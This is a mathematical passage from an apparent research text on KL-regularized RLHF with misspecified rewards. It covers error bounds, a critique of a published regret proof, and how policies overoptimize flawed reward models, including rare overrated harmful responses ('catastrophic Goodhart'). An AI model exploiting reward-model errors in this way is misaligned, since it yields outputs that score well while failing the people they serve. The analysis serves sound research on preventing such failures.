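A fitted reward does harm only through the policy trained on it. Under the bad fit in the four-response instance, a policy that maximizes only the fitted reward always outputs the worthless response C, whereas the KL penalty keeps some probability on the other three responses. The amount of error that reaches the policy depends on β and is given by an exact formula.

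### The gap in terms of the reward error

Let π̂ be the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward and π* the Gibbs policy of the true reward, and write Δ = r̂ − r* for the error of the fitted reward. Both policies reweight the same reference policy, so π_ref cancels from their ratio:

log(π̂(y|x)/π*(y|x)) = Δ(x, y)/β + log(Z*(x)/Ẑ(x)).

Here Z* and Ẑ are the sums that normalize the two policies. Each term of Z* is π_ref·exp(r*/β), and dividing it by Ẑ gives π̂·exp(−Δ/β). The ratio Z*/Ẑ is therefore the average of exp(−Δ/β) under π̂. Averaging the whole equation under π̂ and multiplying by β gives the regularized gap at one prompt:

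β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = E_π̂[Δ] + β·log E_π̂[exp(−Δ/β)].

R(π̂) is the average of this over prompts. The formula holds however r̂ was obtained, and it doesn't require linear rewards or a Bradley–Terry model.

The shift c(x) cancels between the two terms, so the gap depends only on how the error varies between responses. When Δ is small compared with β, the gap is approximately the variance of Δ under π̂ divided by 2β.

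For a bound that holds at any β, suppose that after the best shift at each prompt the fitted reward is off by at most ε̂ on every response. Then Δ lies in an interval of width 2ε̂. Hoeffding's lemma says that if a random variable X has mean μ and lies in an interval of width w, then log E[exp(t(X − μ))] ≤ t²w²/8 for every t. Setting t = −1/β and w = 2ε̂ bounds the gap by ε̂²/(2β). The gap is also at most 2ε̂, because the second term never exceeds minus the smallest value of Δ. Together,

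R(π̂) ≤ min{2ε̂, ε̂²/(2β)}.

The two bounds cross at β = ε̂/4. For larger β, halving the reward error divides the bound by four.

The realizable proof in the opening section lacks this square because it wrote the gap as a sum of three differences and replaced the middle one with zero. The other two add up to at most 2ε̂. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) identifies replacing the middle difference with zero as the step where earlier analyses lost the benefit of the KL penalty. Keeping that difference also explains the fast rates in the realizable case. Sampling error in the reward is of order √(d/n), so its square is of order d/n, and the regularized gap shrinks like 1/n at a fixed β. Misspecification error is also squared, but it does not shrink with more data.

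The quadratic bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their true rewards are 0 and 2ε̂, and the fitted reward is ε̂ for both. The learned policy is then the same as the reference policy, and its regularized gap is β·log cosh(ε̂/β), which approaches ε̂²/(2β) when β is large.

### Which error gets squared

ε̂ is the largest pointwise error of the reward the developer fitted, and ε is that of the closest linear reward, which maximum likelihood may not find. The bound can fail if ε replaces ε̂, as the four-response instance shows. With only A–B and A–D comparisons, Δ is 1 on C and 0 elsewhere, so ε̂ = 0.5, while ε = 0.05. At β = 1, the correct bound is 0.125 and the actual gap is 0.104. Using ε would give a bound of 0.00125, which is below the actual gap.

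To get a bound in terms of ε, we have to include the misspecification amplification. Since ε̂ is half of the largest error in any reward difference, the earlier bound for the best possible comparisons gives

ε̂ ≤ ε·(1 + √d/(4κ)).

The KL formula squares the √d factor, so for large d the bound on the regularized gap is about ε²d/(32κ²β). With 4,096 features and κ = 0.2, ε̂ can be up to 81 times ε. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 at β = 0.1 then requires a linear reward within about 0.0012 of the true reward on every response.

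### Squaring does not help the true reward in the same way

The opening section bounded the true-reward gap by the regularized gap plus β·K(π_opt). The same argument works for any policy π_c that we would like to match. If K is the average KL divergence of π_c from the reference policy, it gives

E_(π_c)[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ ε̂²/(2β) + βK.

Increasing β makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The bound is smallest at β = ε̂/√(2K), where the two terms are equal and their sum is ε̂·√(2K), which is again linear in ε̂.

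The other term in the minimum is 2ε̂ + βK, which approaches 2ε̂ as β goes to zero. So tuning β by this argument gives a better bound than using almost no penalty only if √(2K) is below 2, that is, if K is below 2. A policy that always gives the same response has K = 2 when the reference policy gives that response with probability 0.135. For the 200-token text in the opening section, K was about 139, so ε̂·√(2K) is about 17ε̂.

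A tighter proof could not remove the linear dependence on ε̂. In the example with two equally likely responses, the fitted reward is constant, so the learned policy is the reference policy at every β. Its true reward is ε̂ below that of the better response, and no choice of β can make this loss quadratic in ε̂. The bound with K = log 2 is 1.18ε̂, slightly above the actual loss.

### The policies in the four-response instance

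The table shows the Gibbs policy for four responses with fitted rewards 0, 0.1, 1 and 0.9 and a uniform reference policy. The true rewards are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.9, so the reference policy has an expected true reward of 0.25.

| β | Probability of C | Probability of D | True reward of π̂ | Regularized gap of π̂ | Bound | Regularized gap of π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
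| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.62 |

As β falls from large values, the policy first shifts probability from A and B to C and D. This raises the true reward because D is the best response. The small difference between the fitted rewards of C and D then begins to move probability from D to C. The true reward peaks at about 0.36 near β = 0.35 and drops below the reference policy's at about β = 0.105. At β = 0.02, training has removed almost all the value the model started with.

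The untrained reference policy scores higher than the trained one on the regularized objective in every row. At β = 1, training raised the true reward from 0.25 to 0.32, but the KL penalty of 0.09 outweighed that gain. A small regularized gap, such as the 0.10 here, therefore doesn't show that training was worthwhile, so it helps to compare it with the reference policy's gap.

Better comparisons improve the policy far more than a better β does. If annotators also compare A with C, the limiting fit gives C a reward of 0.01. At β = 0.1, the policy's true reward is then 0.90 and its regularized gap is below 0.0001.

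### Overestimates and underestimates

The bound min{2ε̂, ε̂²/(2β)} uses the worst error on any response. Analysts of online learning would like to replace it with an average under π̂, since those are the responses the learner sees. The exact formula allows this if the fitted reward never underestimates. For x ≥ 0 we have exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, and log(1 + u) ≤ u, so if Δ ≥ 0 everywhere,

R(π̂) ≤ E[Δ²]/(2β), with the responses drawn from π̂.

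The inequality can fail when the fitted reward underestimates a response. Suppose the fitted reward is exact except on one response, which it rates 1 too low, and the learned policy gives that response with probability 0.001. At β = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.005, but the actual gap is 0.31. Because the policy rarely produces the underestimated response, its samples contain little evidence of the error. The policy tends to produce a response whose reward is overestimated, so the learner can discover that kind of error from the samples.

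This asymmetry is why online algorithms use optimism. The learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of every response, large enough to make an underestimate unlikely. Regret is the sum of the regularized gaps of the policies the learner used. Zhao and colleagues use optimism to prove the first regret bound for KL-regularized contextual bandits that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds and requires no coverage assumption. Their theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward.

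### An online theorem under misspecification

Hong and colleagues remove that assumption. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, the learner samples a response from its current policy, and it observes the response's reward plus noise. The learner has a class of N reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and the best of them is within ζ of the true reward everywhere. This ζ, which is given to the learner, is the approximation error without the harmless shift. It is unrelated to the slope ζ in the bound of Chen and colleagues.

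Their algorithm, MR-KL-UCB, does the following in each round:

1. It fits a reward function from the class to all past observations by least squares.
2. For each response it computes an uncertainty U. To find U, take two functions in the class, and divide their disagreement on this response by √(λ + S), where S is the sum of their squared disagreements on past data. U is the largest such ratio.
3. It adds the bonus min{1, ρU + ζ} to the fitted reward and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.
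4. It samples a response from the Gibbs policy of this optimistic reward.

Zhao and colleagues show that, for linear rewards, U is at most the length of the feature vector in the inverse-matrix norm. Like the norm in the amplification bound, U is larger for responses unlike those already tried, so those responses get a larger bonus. The eluder dimension d_E is the largest possible sum of min{1, U²} over T rounds. It measures how often the learner can encounter responses whose rewards are still uncertain given the earlier data. With d features, d_E is of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

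The theorem sets ρ to the order of √log(NT/δ) and requires λ to be at least of order d_E + log(NT/δ) + Tζ². With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most of order

(1/β)·[d_E·log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

Setting ζ = 0 recovers the bound of Zhao and colleagues. Otherwise, after we divide by T, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and an average regularized gap of order ζ²/β remains.

This is the quadratic bound from the exact formula, with the approximation error in place of the fitted error. If it holds, an online learner would avoid the amplification entirely, with no dimension factor in its bound.

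Two features of the setting limit the theorem's use for RLHF, even if it is right. First, the learner observes rewards directly, as it would with an automatic check of correctness, rather than inferring them from comparisons. Zhao and colleagues say that known techniques readily extend their results to preferences, whereas Hong and colleagues list preference feedback as future work. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift, and their precision depends on the slope of σ, so an extension would need bonuses on reward differences and would bring back a factor like 1/κ. Second, the learner must know ζ to compute its bonus, although methods exist for trying several values. If the value it uses is too small, the optimistic reward may underestimate the true reward of a good response.

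### A missing dimension factor

The absence of a dimension factor depends on one step in the appendix. The paper by Hong and colleagues is in the proceedings of the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, but the supplement with the proofs carries a notice that it was not necessarily peer reviewed.

The proof first compares the least-squares fit with the best function in the class. A bias of up to ζ in each observation can make the fit differ from that function, and the sum of their squared differences on past data can reach order log(NT/δ) + Tζ², which is why λ has to be so large. By the definition of U, the two functions can differ on a new response by up to U·√(2λ). For the bonus to cover this difference, ρ must be of order √λ, which grows like ζ√T. The stated value of ρ, √log(NT/δ), is too small when Tζ² is much larger than log(NT/δ).

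The appendix avoids this by redefining uncertainty as the largest disagreement on a response between any two functions whose squared disagreements on past data sum to at most λ. The new definition has no denominator. A multiplier of 1 is then enough, so √log(NT/δ) is too. The Tζ² term is now part of the uncertainty instead of the multiplier.

The factor λ should reappear when the proof sums the squared uncertainties over all rounds. Hong and colleagues bound this sum by a constant times d_E, citing a standard counting argument, but for the new definition the standard argument gives λ·d_E.

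A simple case shows that the factor λ is needed. Suppose the class can assign each of 25 responses any reward between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and the learner tries each response 400 times, for 10,000 rounds in total. With ζ = 0.1, Tζ² is 100, so we take λ = 100. After n tries of a response, two functions can still differ on it by √(100/n), or by 1 if n is below 100. The squared uncertainties add up to about 5,975, while the eluder dimension is about 40. The ratio between them grows with λ, so no fixed constant can replace λ in the inequality.

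In the same case, the dimension enters because the T tries are split among d responses, so each response gets T/d. When λ = Tζ², the squared uncertainty at the end is λ/(T/d) = dζ². A bias of ζ in every observation therefore leaves an uncertainty of ζ√d, as in the fixed-data analysis.

Using the appendix's definition with a multiplier of 1 and the usual counting argument, the rest of the proof gives a regret of order

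(d_E/β)·[log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

The sampling error term is unchanged, and the misspecification term gains a factor of d_E. Adapting the proof of Zhao and colleagues gives the same bound, because their confidence set requires ρ² to cover both λ and the squared differences. The long-run average gap is of order d_E·ζ²/β, which is what we get by substituting an error of ζ√d into the quadratic bound.

### A hidden response under the KL penalty

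The theorem of Hong and colleagues could be true even though its proof has a gap. We can test it on the hard instance of Lattimore and colleagues, in which one of k responses is better than the rest and the features don't reveal which. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, observe that this instance violates the assumptions of earlier bounds based on the eluder dimension, so it does not contradict them. But Hong and colleagues' theorem allows exactly this kind of misspecification, which makes the instance a fair test.

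Without a KL penalty, a learner who misses the hidden response loses its whole advantage a over the others. With the penalty, even the optimal policy has to pay for moving there. If the reference policy gives the hidden response with probability p, concentrating on it costs β·log(1/p). Knowing where it is improves the regularized objective by

β·log(1 − p + p·exp(a/β)) ≈ max{0, a − β·log(1/p)},

where the approximation is off by at most β·log 2. The hard instance survives only if the advantage exceeds the charge.

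Both cases can occur. With d features and k responses, the instance allows an advantage of a = ε·√((d − 1)/(8 log k)). Take 4,096 features, 2,000 responses that the reference policy gives equally often, and ε = 0.05. The advantage is 0.41, and the KL penalty for always choosing the hidden response is 7.6β, so the advantage exceeds the penalty when β is below about 0.054. At β = 0.02, a learner that has not found the hidden response has a regularized gap of about 0.26, more than five times ε. A learner that can try only half the responses will miss it half the time. At β = 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.76, and even the optimal policy rarely chooses the hidden response.

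The penalty also limits how many samples it takes to find a hidden response that matters. A response with advantage a matters for the regularized gap only if its probability p under the reference policy is at least about exp(−a/β). Sampling from the reference policy therefore finds it after at most about exp(a/β) attempts on average, regardless of the number of features. For an advantage of 0.41, this limit is about 60 attempts at β = 0.1 and about 800 million at β = 0.02.

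Single long texts are usually far too improbable to matter in this sense. The 200-token answer from the opening section would incur a KL penalty of 6.9 at β = 0.05, which exceeds any reward between 0 and 1. The learner still misses the answer's true reward, but the regularized gap does not include that loss because π* misses it too.

Now return to the theorem. Use equally likely responses, with ζ as the approximation error, and choose β = a/(2 log k). The charge is then half the advantage, and a learner who has not found the hidden response has a gap of at least about a/2 in every round. Compared with the long-run average of ζ²/β in the theorem, this gap is larger by a factor of

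(d − 1)/(32·log² k).

If log k grows like the cube root of d, the factor increases without limit as d grows. A class with k linear rewards, one for each place where the good response could be, satisfies the assumptions. For this class, the sampling term in the theorem grows only polynomially in d, while the number of responses to search grows exponentially in the cube root of d. The sampling term is therefore negligible for many rounds in which the learner has almost certainly not found the good response. The published bound cannot hold in those rounds with any universal constant. The corrected bound can hold there, and the instance shows that its dimension factor is necessary up to logarithms.

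The dimension may matter less for the sampling term. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* proves a polylogarithmic regret bound in the realizable case that does not depend explicitly on the eluder dimension. The hidden response rules out a comparable improvement for the term with ζ.

### Compared with bandits that have no KL penalty

For ordinary linear bandits with approximation error ε, Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase it tries responses according to a near-optimal design, fits a linear reward, and eliminates those that look clearly worse than the best. Its regret in expected reward over T rounds is at most of order

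√(dT·log(Tk)) + εT√d·log T.

The second term adds an average loss of about ε√d per round, up to a logarithmic factor. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) uses the hidden-response instance to prove a matching lower bound. If there are A actions and the horizon is too short to try them all, any learner loses at least (ε/2)·√((d − 1)/(8 log A)) per round on average.

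Elimination is hard to apply when the available responses change with the prompt, so researchers usually use optimistic algorithms instead. Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB, the standard one for linear rewards, is unreliable in this setting under misspecification. They correct it by enlarging the bonus, which again requires knowing ε. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) summarizes later work that does not require knowing ε. The paper gives the misspecification term as ε√(dT), but the lower bound grows in proportion to T, so the term should presumably be ε√d·T.

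The corrected KL bound has an average gap of order dε²/β, which is smaller than the unregularized loss of order ε√d when β exceeds ε√d. With 4,096 features and β = 0.05, that requires ε below about 0.0008. However, the KL gap doesn't count reward that π* itself gives up. Comparing the learner's true reward with that of a policy at KL divergence K adds another βK per round. At the best β, the total is of order ε√(dK), so for a fixed K the regularized learner's loss in true reward is again proportional to ε√d.

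### Responses built in many steps

Hong and colleagues extend their analysis to episodes of H steps, in which each action affects what comes next and has its own KL penalty, as when a language model picks one token at a time. The learner plans backward from the last step. At each step it fits a value function to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, adds a bonus, and takes the Gibbs policy of the result. The value of a state is β·log E[exp(Q/β)], where Q is the estimated value of an action and the average is over the reference policy. The misspecification condition requires that, at every step, some function in the class be within ζ of the target being fitted.

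Their regret bound over T episodes is, up to logarithms,

(1/β)·[H²·d_RL + H³·Tζ²],

where d_RL is the sum of the eluder dimensions at the separate steps. The powers of H come from squaring accumulated errors. The value error at one step can contain the fitting errors of all later steps, and the square of a sum of H terms can be H times the sum of their squares. Adding this up over the H steps of an episode gives another factor of H. Each of the H fits contributes its own ζ², which makes H³.

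For a 200-token response, H³ is 8 million. The rewards add up to at most 200, so with β = 0.05 and a constant of 1 in the bound, the misspecification term is informative only if ζ is below about 0.0011. The proof uses the same count of squared uncertainties as before, so the H³ term also lacks a dimension factor. Hong and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce the dependence on H. Treating the whole response as one choice removes H from the bound, but the reward class then has to score complete texts to within ζ.

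## Does staying close to the reference policy limit the damage?

The previous section's bounds on the regularized gap require the fitted reward to be nearly right on every response, which nobody can check for a language model. Developers can check the average error on a held-out sample, and they rely on the KL penalty for the rest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy close to the reward model's training distribution, where the reward model's errors should be small. How well this works depends on β and on the reward model's errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

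### How far the Gibbs policy can move

Suppose the fitted reward lies between 0 and R_max. The normalizing sum Z(x) is then at least 1, so the Gibbs policy satisfies

π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R_max/β).

The ratio comes close to this limit when the reward model assigns R_max to one very rare response and 0 to all others. The average squared error under π̂ can therefore be up to exp(R_max/β) times the average under π_ref.

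To turn this into a guarantee, let v² be the variance of the error Δ = r̂ − r* under the reference policy, averaged over prompts. A variance ignores the harmless shift. For two Gibbs policies, β·[KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂)] equals the average error under π̂ minus the average error under π*. If r* also lies between 0 and R_max, the ratio bound covers both policies, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

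R(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] ≤ 2v·exp(R_max/(2β)).

With R_max = 1, the right-hand side is 3.3v at β = 1, 297v at β = 0.1 and about 1.4 × 10¹¹·v at β = 0.02. The last value is too large to be useful for any v a developer could measure.

The problem arises in a simple case where the reward model correctly gives 0.5 to ordinary responses but gives 1 to a family of flawed responses whose true reward is 0. The table shows how common these flawed responses must be under the reference policy for the Gibbs policy to produce them half the time.

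| β | exp(1/β) | Share of flawed responses under π_ref | Root-mean-square error under π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.0067 | 0.082 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000037 |

At β = 1, the penalty limits the damage as developers hope, because only a very common error can dominate the policy's output. At β = 0.02, the policy loses half its true reward to responses that the reference policy produces once in 72 billion samples, which is too rare to appear in any test set. If the test pairs don't come from the reference policy, the error can grow by a further factor equal to the largest ratio between the two distributions.

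### When a small step helps

These are worst cases, and training on an imperfect reward often helps. Write t = 1/β. As t grows from zero, the Gibbs policy starts at π_ref and moves toward responses with a high fitted reward. Differentiating the Gibbs formula gives the rate at which its true reward changes:

d/dt E_π̂[r*] = Cov_π̂(r̂, r*).

This is the covariance between r̂ and r* under π_ref among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A small step away from the reference policy therefore raises the true reward exactly when this average is positive.

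The regularized objective needs more than that. For small t, the true reward rises by about t·Cov(r̂, r*). The KL divergence is about t²·Var(r̂)/2, and multiplying by β = 1/t turns this into a charge of t·Var(r̂)/2. The objective rises only if

Cov(r̂, r*) > ½·Var(r̂).

An identity in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the factor of one half. The fitted reward of the Gibbs policy exceeds that of the reference policy by exactly β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. When the policy moves only a little from the reference, these two divergences are nearly equal, so the KL penalty is about half the gain in fitted reward. The gain in true reward must be at least that large to offset the penalty.

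The condition is equivalent to requiring a slope greater than one half in a regression of the true reward on the fitted reward. Expanding Var(r̂ − r*) shows that it is also equivalent to Var(r̂ − r*) < Var(r*), so the error must vary less than the true reward does.

In the four-response instance with A–B and A–D comparisons and a uniform reference policy, the covariance is 0.08 and half the variance of r̂ is 0.1025. A small step raises the true reward because the covariance is positive, but lowers the regularized objective because the covariance is less than half the variance. This is why the reference policy scored higher than the trained one on that objective at β = 1.

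The failure is partly due to the scale of the fitted reward. Multiplying the fitted reward by a positive factor a multiplies the covariance by a and the variance by a², so if the covariance is positive, the condition holds when a is small enough. In this instance, it holds for any a below 0.78. A developer with a small sample of trusted true rewards from the reference policy could estimate the slope of true reward on fitted reward (0.39 here) and shrink the fitted reward accordingly.

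*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a misspecified reward as α times the true reward plus 1 − α times a spurious feature that annotators favor but that doesn't make a response acceptable. If the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the true reward under π_ref and has the same variance, a small step raises the true reward for every positive α, but raises the regularized objective only if α exceeds 0.29. The paper warns that the relation between the two parts may change between the preference data and deployment, so a positive covariance in the preference data is only weak evidence of one in deployment.

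Even without such a change, the covariance can turn negative as the policy moves. In the four-response instance, it reaches zero near β = 0.35, where the true reward peaks, and is negative for smaller β. This can't happen if r̂ and r* are jointly normal under π_ref, because the Gibbs policy then shifts their means but leaves their covariance unchanged. In that case, the true reward would keep rising as β falls. So overoptimization, where more optimization of the fitted reward lowers the true one, depends on how the two rewards are related far from their averages.

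### Light-tailed errors

For some errors, a bound on the KL divergence is enough. Call the error sub-Gaussian with parameter s if, under the reference policy and with mean m, it satisfies E[exp(t(Δ − m))] ≤ exp(s²t²/2) for every t. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For any policy π with average KL divergence K from the reference policy,

E_π[Δ] − E_π_ref[Δ] ≤ s·√(2K).

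Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a bound of this form for the gain in a reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof that also works for the error. The proof starts from the entropy inequality E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_π_ref[exp(f)], which holds for any function f. Setting f = t(Δ − m) and dividing by t bounds the shift in the average error by K/t + ts²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/s.

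The true reward therefore rises by at least the rise in fitted reward minus s√(2K). Developers can measure the fitted reward and K. For example, if s is 0.2 and training raises the fitted reward by 1 at K = 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.6.

It is hard to know s, because it can be large even when the average error is small. Suppose the reward model is exact except for an error of 1 on a response that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 samples. Under the reference policy, the standard deviation of the error is 0.0067. But a policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of 10 from the reference policy and an average error of 1, so s must be at least 1/√20, or 0.22. A test set of a few thousand samples would probably not include the response.

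### Heavy-tailed errors

If the tail is heavy enough, no bound of this kind exists. Kwa and colleagues write the fitted reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx). Suppose the fitted reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy. They prove that for any target and any positive KL limit, some policy has an expected fitted reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit.

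The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold h to c/h, while leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. These rewards are at least h, so the expected reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/h)·log(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding h. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than h, so the divergence goes to zero as h increases.

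For example, suppose the probability of an error above x is x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 increases the average error by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.02. With a threshold of a million, the average error can rise by the same amount at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the error were sub-Gaussian with s = 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 could change its average by at most 0.2.

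This construction works for language models because a reward model scores the finished text, and each token is added to the text before it. A policy can therefore reweight whole texts by their reward and still produce them token by token. If the true reward has a light tail, its average barely changes at such a small KL divergence, so almost all of the gain in the reward model's score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

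None of this requires the error to be independent of the true reward, but the theorem only shows that bad policies exist. With a heavy-tailed reward, Z(x) is infinite at every β, so training has no Gibbs policy to approach, and Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They consider a bad outcome likely if developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target.

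The reassuring half of the paper does require independence. If the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward, the true reward of the Gibbs policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The weight exp((r* + Δ)/β) is the product of a factor in r* and a factor in Δ. Under independence, the average of the Δ factor is the same at every value of r*, so the true rewards have the same distribution as if the developer had optimized r* itself. For small β, the policy exists only if the tails are thinner than every exponential.

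Kwa and colleagues show that, without independence, a light-tailed error that averages zero at every value of the true reward is not enough. In their example, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly every response with a very high fitted reward then has a mediocre true reward and a large error. The average true reward of responses with a fitted reward above h goes to 1 as h grows, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because among the mediocre responses the better ones need a smaller error to reach h. With either value, the average true reward stays bounded however hard the developer optimizes, whereas under independence it would grow without bound.

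This example selects responses above a threshold, without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about such selection, both assuming that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavy, and heavier than the true reward's, then as the threshold rises, selection eventually yields no more true reward than random choice. If the error's tail is very thin and the true reward is unbounded, the true reward of the selected responses grows without limit.

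Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 random token sequences, the Pythia model's rewards looked approximately normal, while the result for Starling was ambiguous. Starling's rewards also looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. Because random samples give little information about the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with a high reward. The best sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's own texts, and its probability under the language model was about exp(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the language model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

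This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but it concerns the total reward, from which Kwa and colleagues infer that the error is probably light-tailed too. They add that the error is probably not independent of the true reward in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

### Bounded rewards

The linear rewards in the earlier bounds lie between −B and B, so they cannot have heavy tails and the theorem doesn't formally apply to them. Kwa and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly apply to any language model with a limited context either, because such a model can produce only finitely many texts. They treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it can reach large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

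If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error lies in an interval of width 2. By Hoeffding's lemma, it is sub-Gaussian with s at most 1, so a KL divergence of K changes the average error by at most √(2K). This rules out a large change at a negligible KL divergence, but at K = 0.5 the bound equals the full range of the true reward. The flawed responses in the earlier table had bounded rewards, and they accounted for half the policy's probability at β = 0.02, where the KL divergence was about 12.

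### Low test error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, studies this gap between test error and policy quality. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below some tolerance leads to a policy with low regret. Regret here is how far the policy's true reward falls below the best achievable, divided by the difference between the best and worst achievable true reward.

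Every distribution that gives each response a positive probability is safe if the tolerance is small enough. With a single prompt and no penalty, this is because the policy picks the response that the reward model ranks first, so its loss is at most the error on that response plus the error on the truly best one. If the data distribution gives every response a probability of at least p_min, that sum is at most the average error divided by p_min. The bound for sequential problems in Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper also contains the smallest probability, and the paper shows that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the average error has to be below about one millionth of the acceptable loss.

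With a fixed tolerance, the result reverses. A distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy uses only responses whose total probability in the data is below the tolerance. The reward model can then rate those responses far too highly while being right about all the others. The summary gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. A harmful answer with an emoji in place of every space is so rare in the training data that a large error on it barely affects the average error. If there are enough bad policies that share no responses, no data distribution is safe, because at least one policy's responses must have a total probability below the tolerance.

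Regularization can help, but it doesn't remove the problem. With any continuous penalty that is smallest at the reference policy, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided that the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalized true reward. But for any fixed penalty weight and tolerance, the data are unsafe if a worst-case policy's responses are rare enough in them.

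The version of the result for RLHF uses Bradley–Terry preferences, a KL penalty, and comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. It assumes that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and that for every prompt, some response has a low true reward and a sufficiently small probability under that policy. Under those conditions, a reward model can predict choices almost perfectly on average and still produce a policy with high regret. Fluri expects the conditions to hold for language models because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

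The penalty doesn't help because a reward model can have a small average error under the reference policy and still greatly overrate a rare bad response. If a bad response has probability p under the reference policy and the reward model rates it about β·log(1/p) above everything else, the Gibbs policy produces it about half the time. This error adds about p·β·log(1/p) to the average, which goes to zero as p does. At β = 1 and p = 10⁻⁹, a fitted reward about 21 points too high adds only 0.00000002 to the average error. With a larger β, the bad response needs a higher score, but a rarer response can have a higher score at the same average error.

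In this argument, the reward model can give arbitrarily high scores. If fitted rewards must lie between 0 and R_max, responses with total probability F under the reference policy have total probability at most F·exp(R_max/β) under the Gibbs policy. With R_max = 1 and F = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 2.2% at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.02 it exceeds 1 and so gives no protection. Bounding the fitted reward and keeping β moderate therefore limit the damage together, though neither does so alone.

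The results also describe the worst case over reward models. Fluri says they do not account for how likely training is to produce that worst-case model. A linear reward cannot freely raise the score of one response, because the same weights apply to all the others. In the four-response instance, however, the linear reward had zero error on all compared pairs and still ranked the worthless response C first.

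### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty and propose using the χ² divergence. Let X(π) = E[(π/π_ref − 1)²], with responses drawn from the reference policy, and replace the KL charge with β·X(π)/2. Close to the reference policy, the two charges are nearly equal. Further away, the χ² charge grows much faster. Its optimal policy is

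π̂(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{0, (r̂(x, y) − ν(x))/β},

where ν(x) makes the probabilities add to one. The probability now grows linearly with the fitted reward, so the ratio to the reference policy is at most 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1, this is 2, 11 and 51 at β = 1, 0.1 and 0.02, where the exponential limits were 2.7, 22,026 and 5.2 × 10²¹.

The linear form also strengthens the covariance condition. As long as no response has reached probability zero, the true reward exceeds that of the reference policy by exactly Cov(r̂, r*)/β, with the covariance still measured under π_ref. Positive covariance therefore guarantees an improvement at every β for which this holds. In the four-response instance, it holds down to β = 0.5, where the true reward is 0.41. The true reward peaks at 0.42 at a slightly smaller β, compared with 0.36 for the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the true reward is 0.34 for the χ²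 policy and 0.24 for the KL policy. At β = 0.02, the χ² policy always outputs C and its true reward is zero. The penalty doesn't prevent this because C has probability 1/4 under the reference policy, so always outputting it requires a ratio of 4, which is well within the limit.

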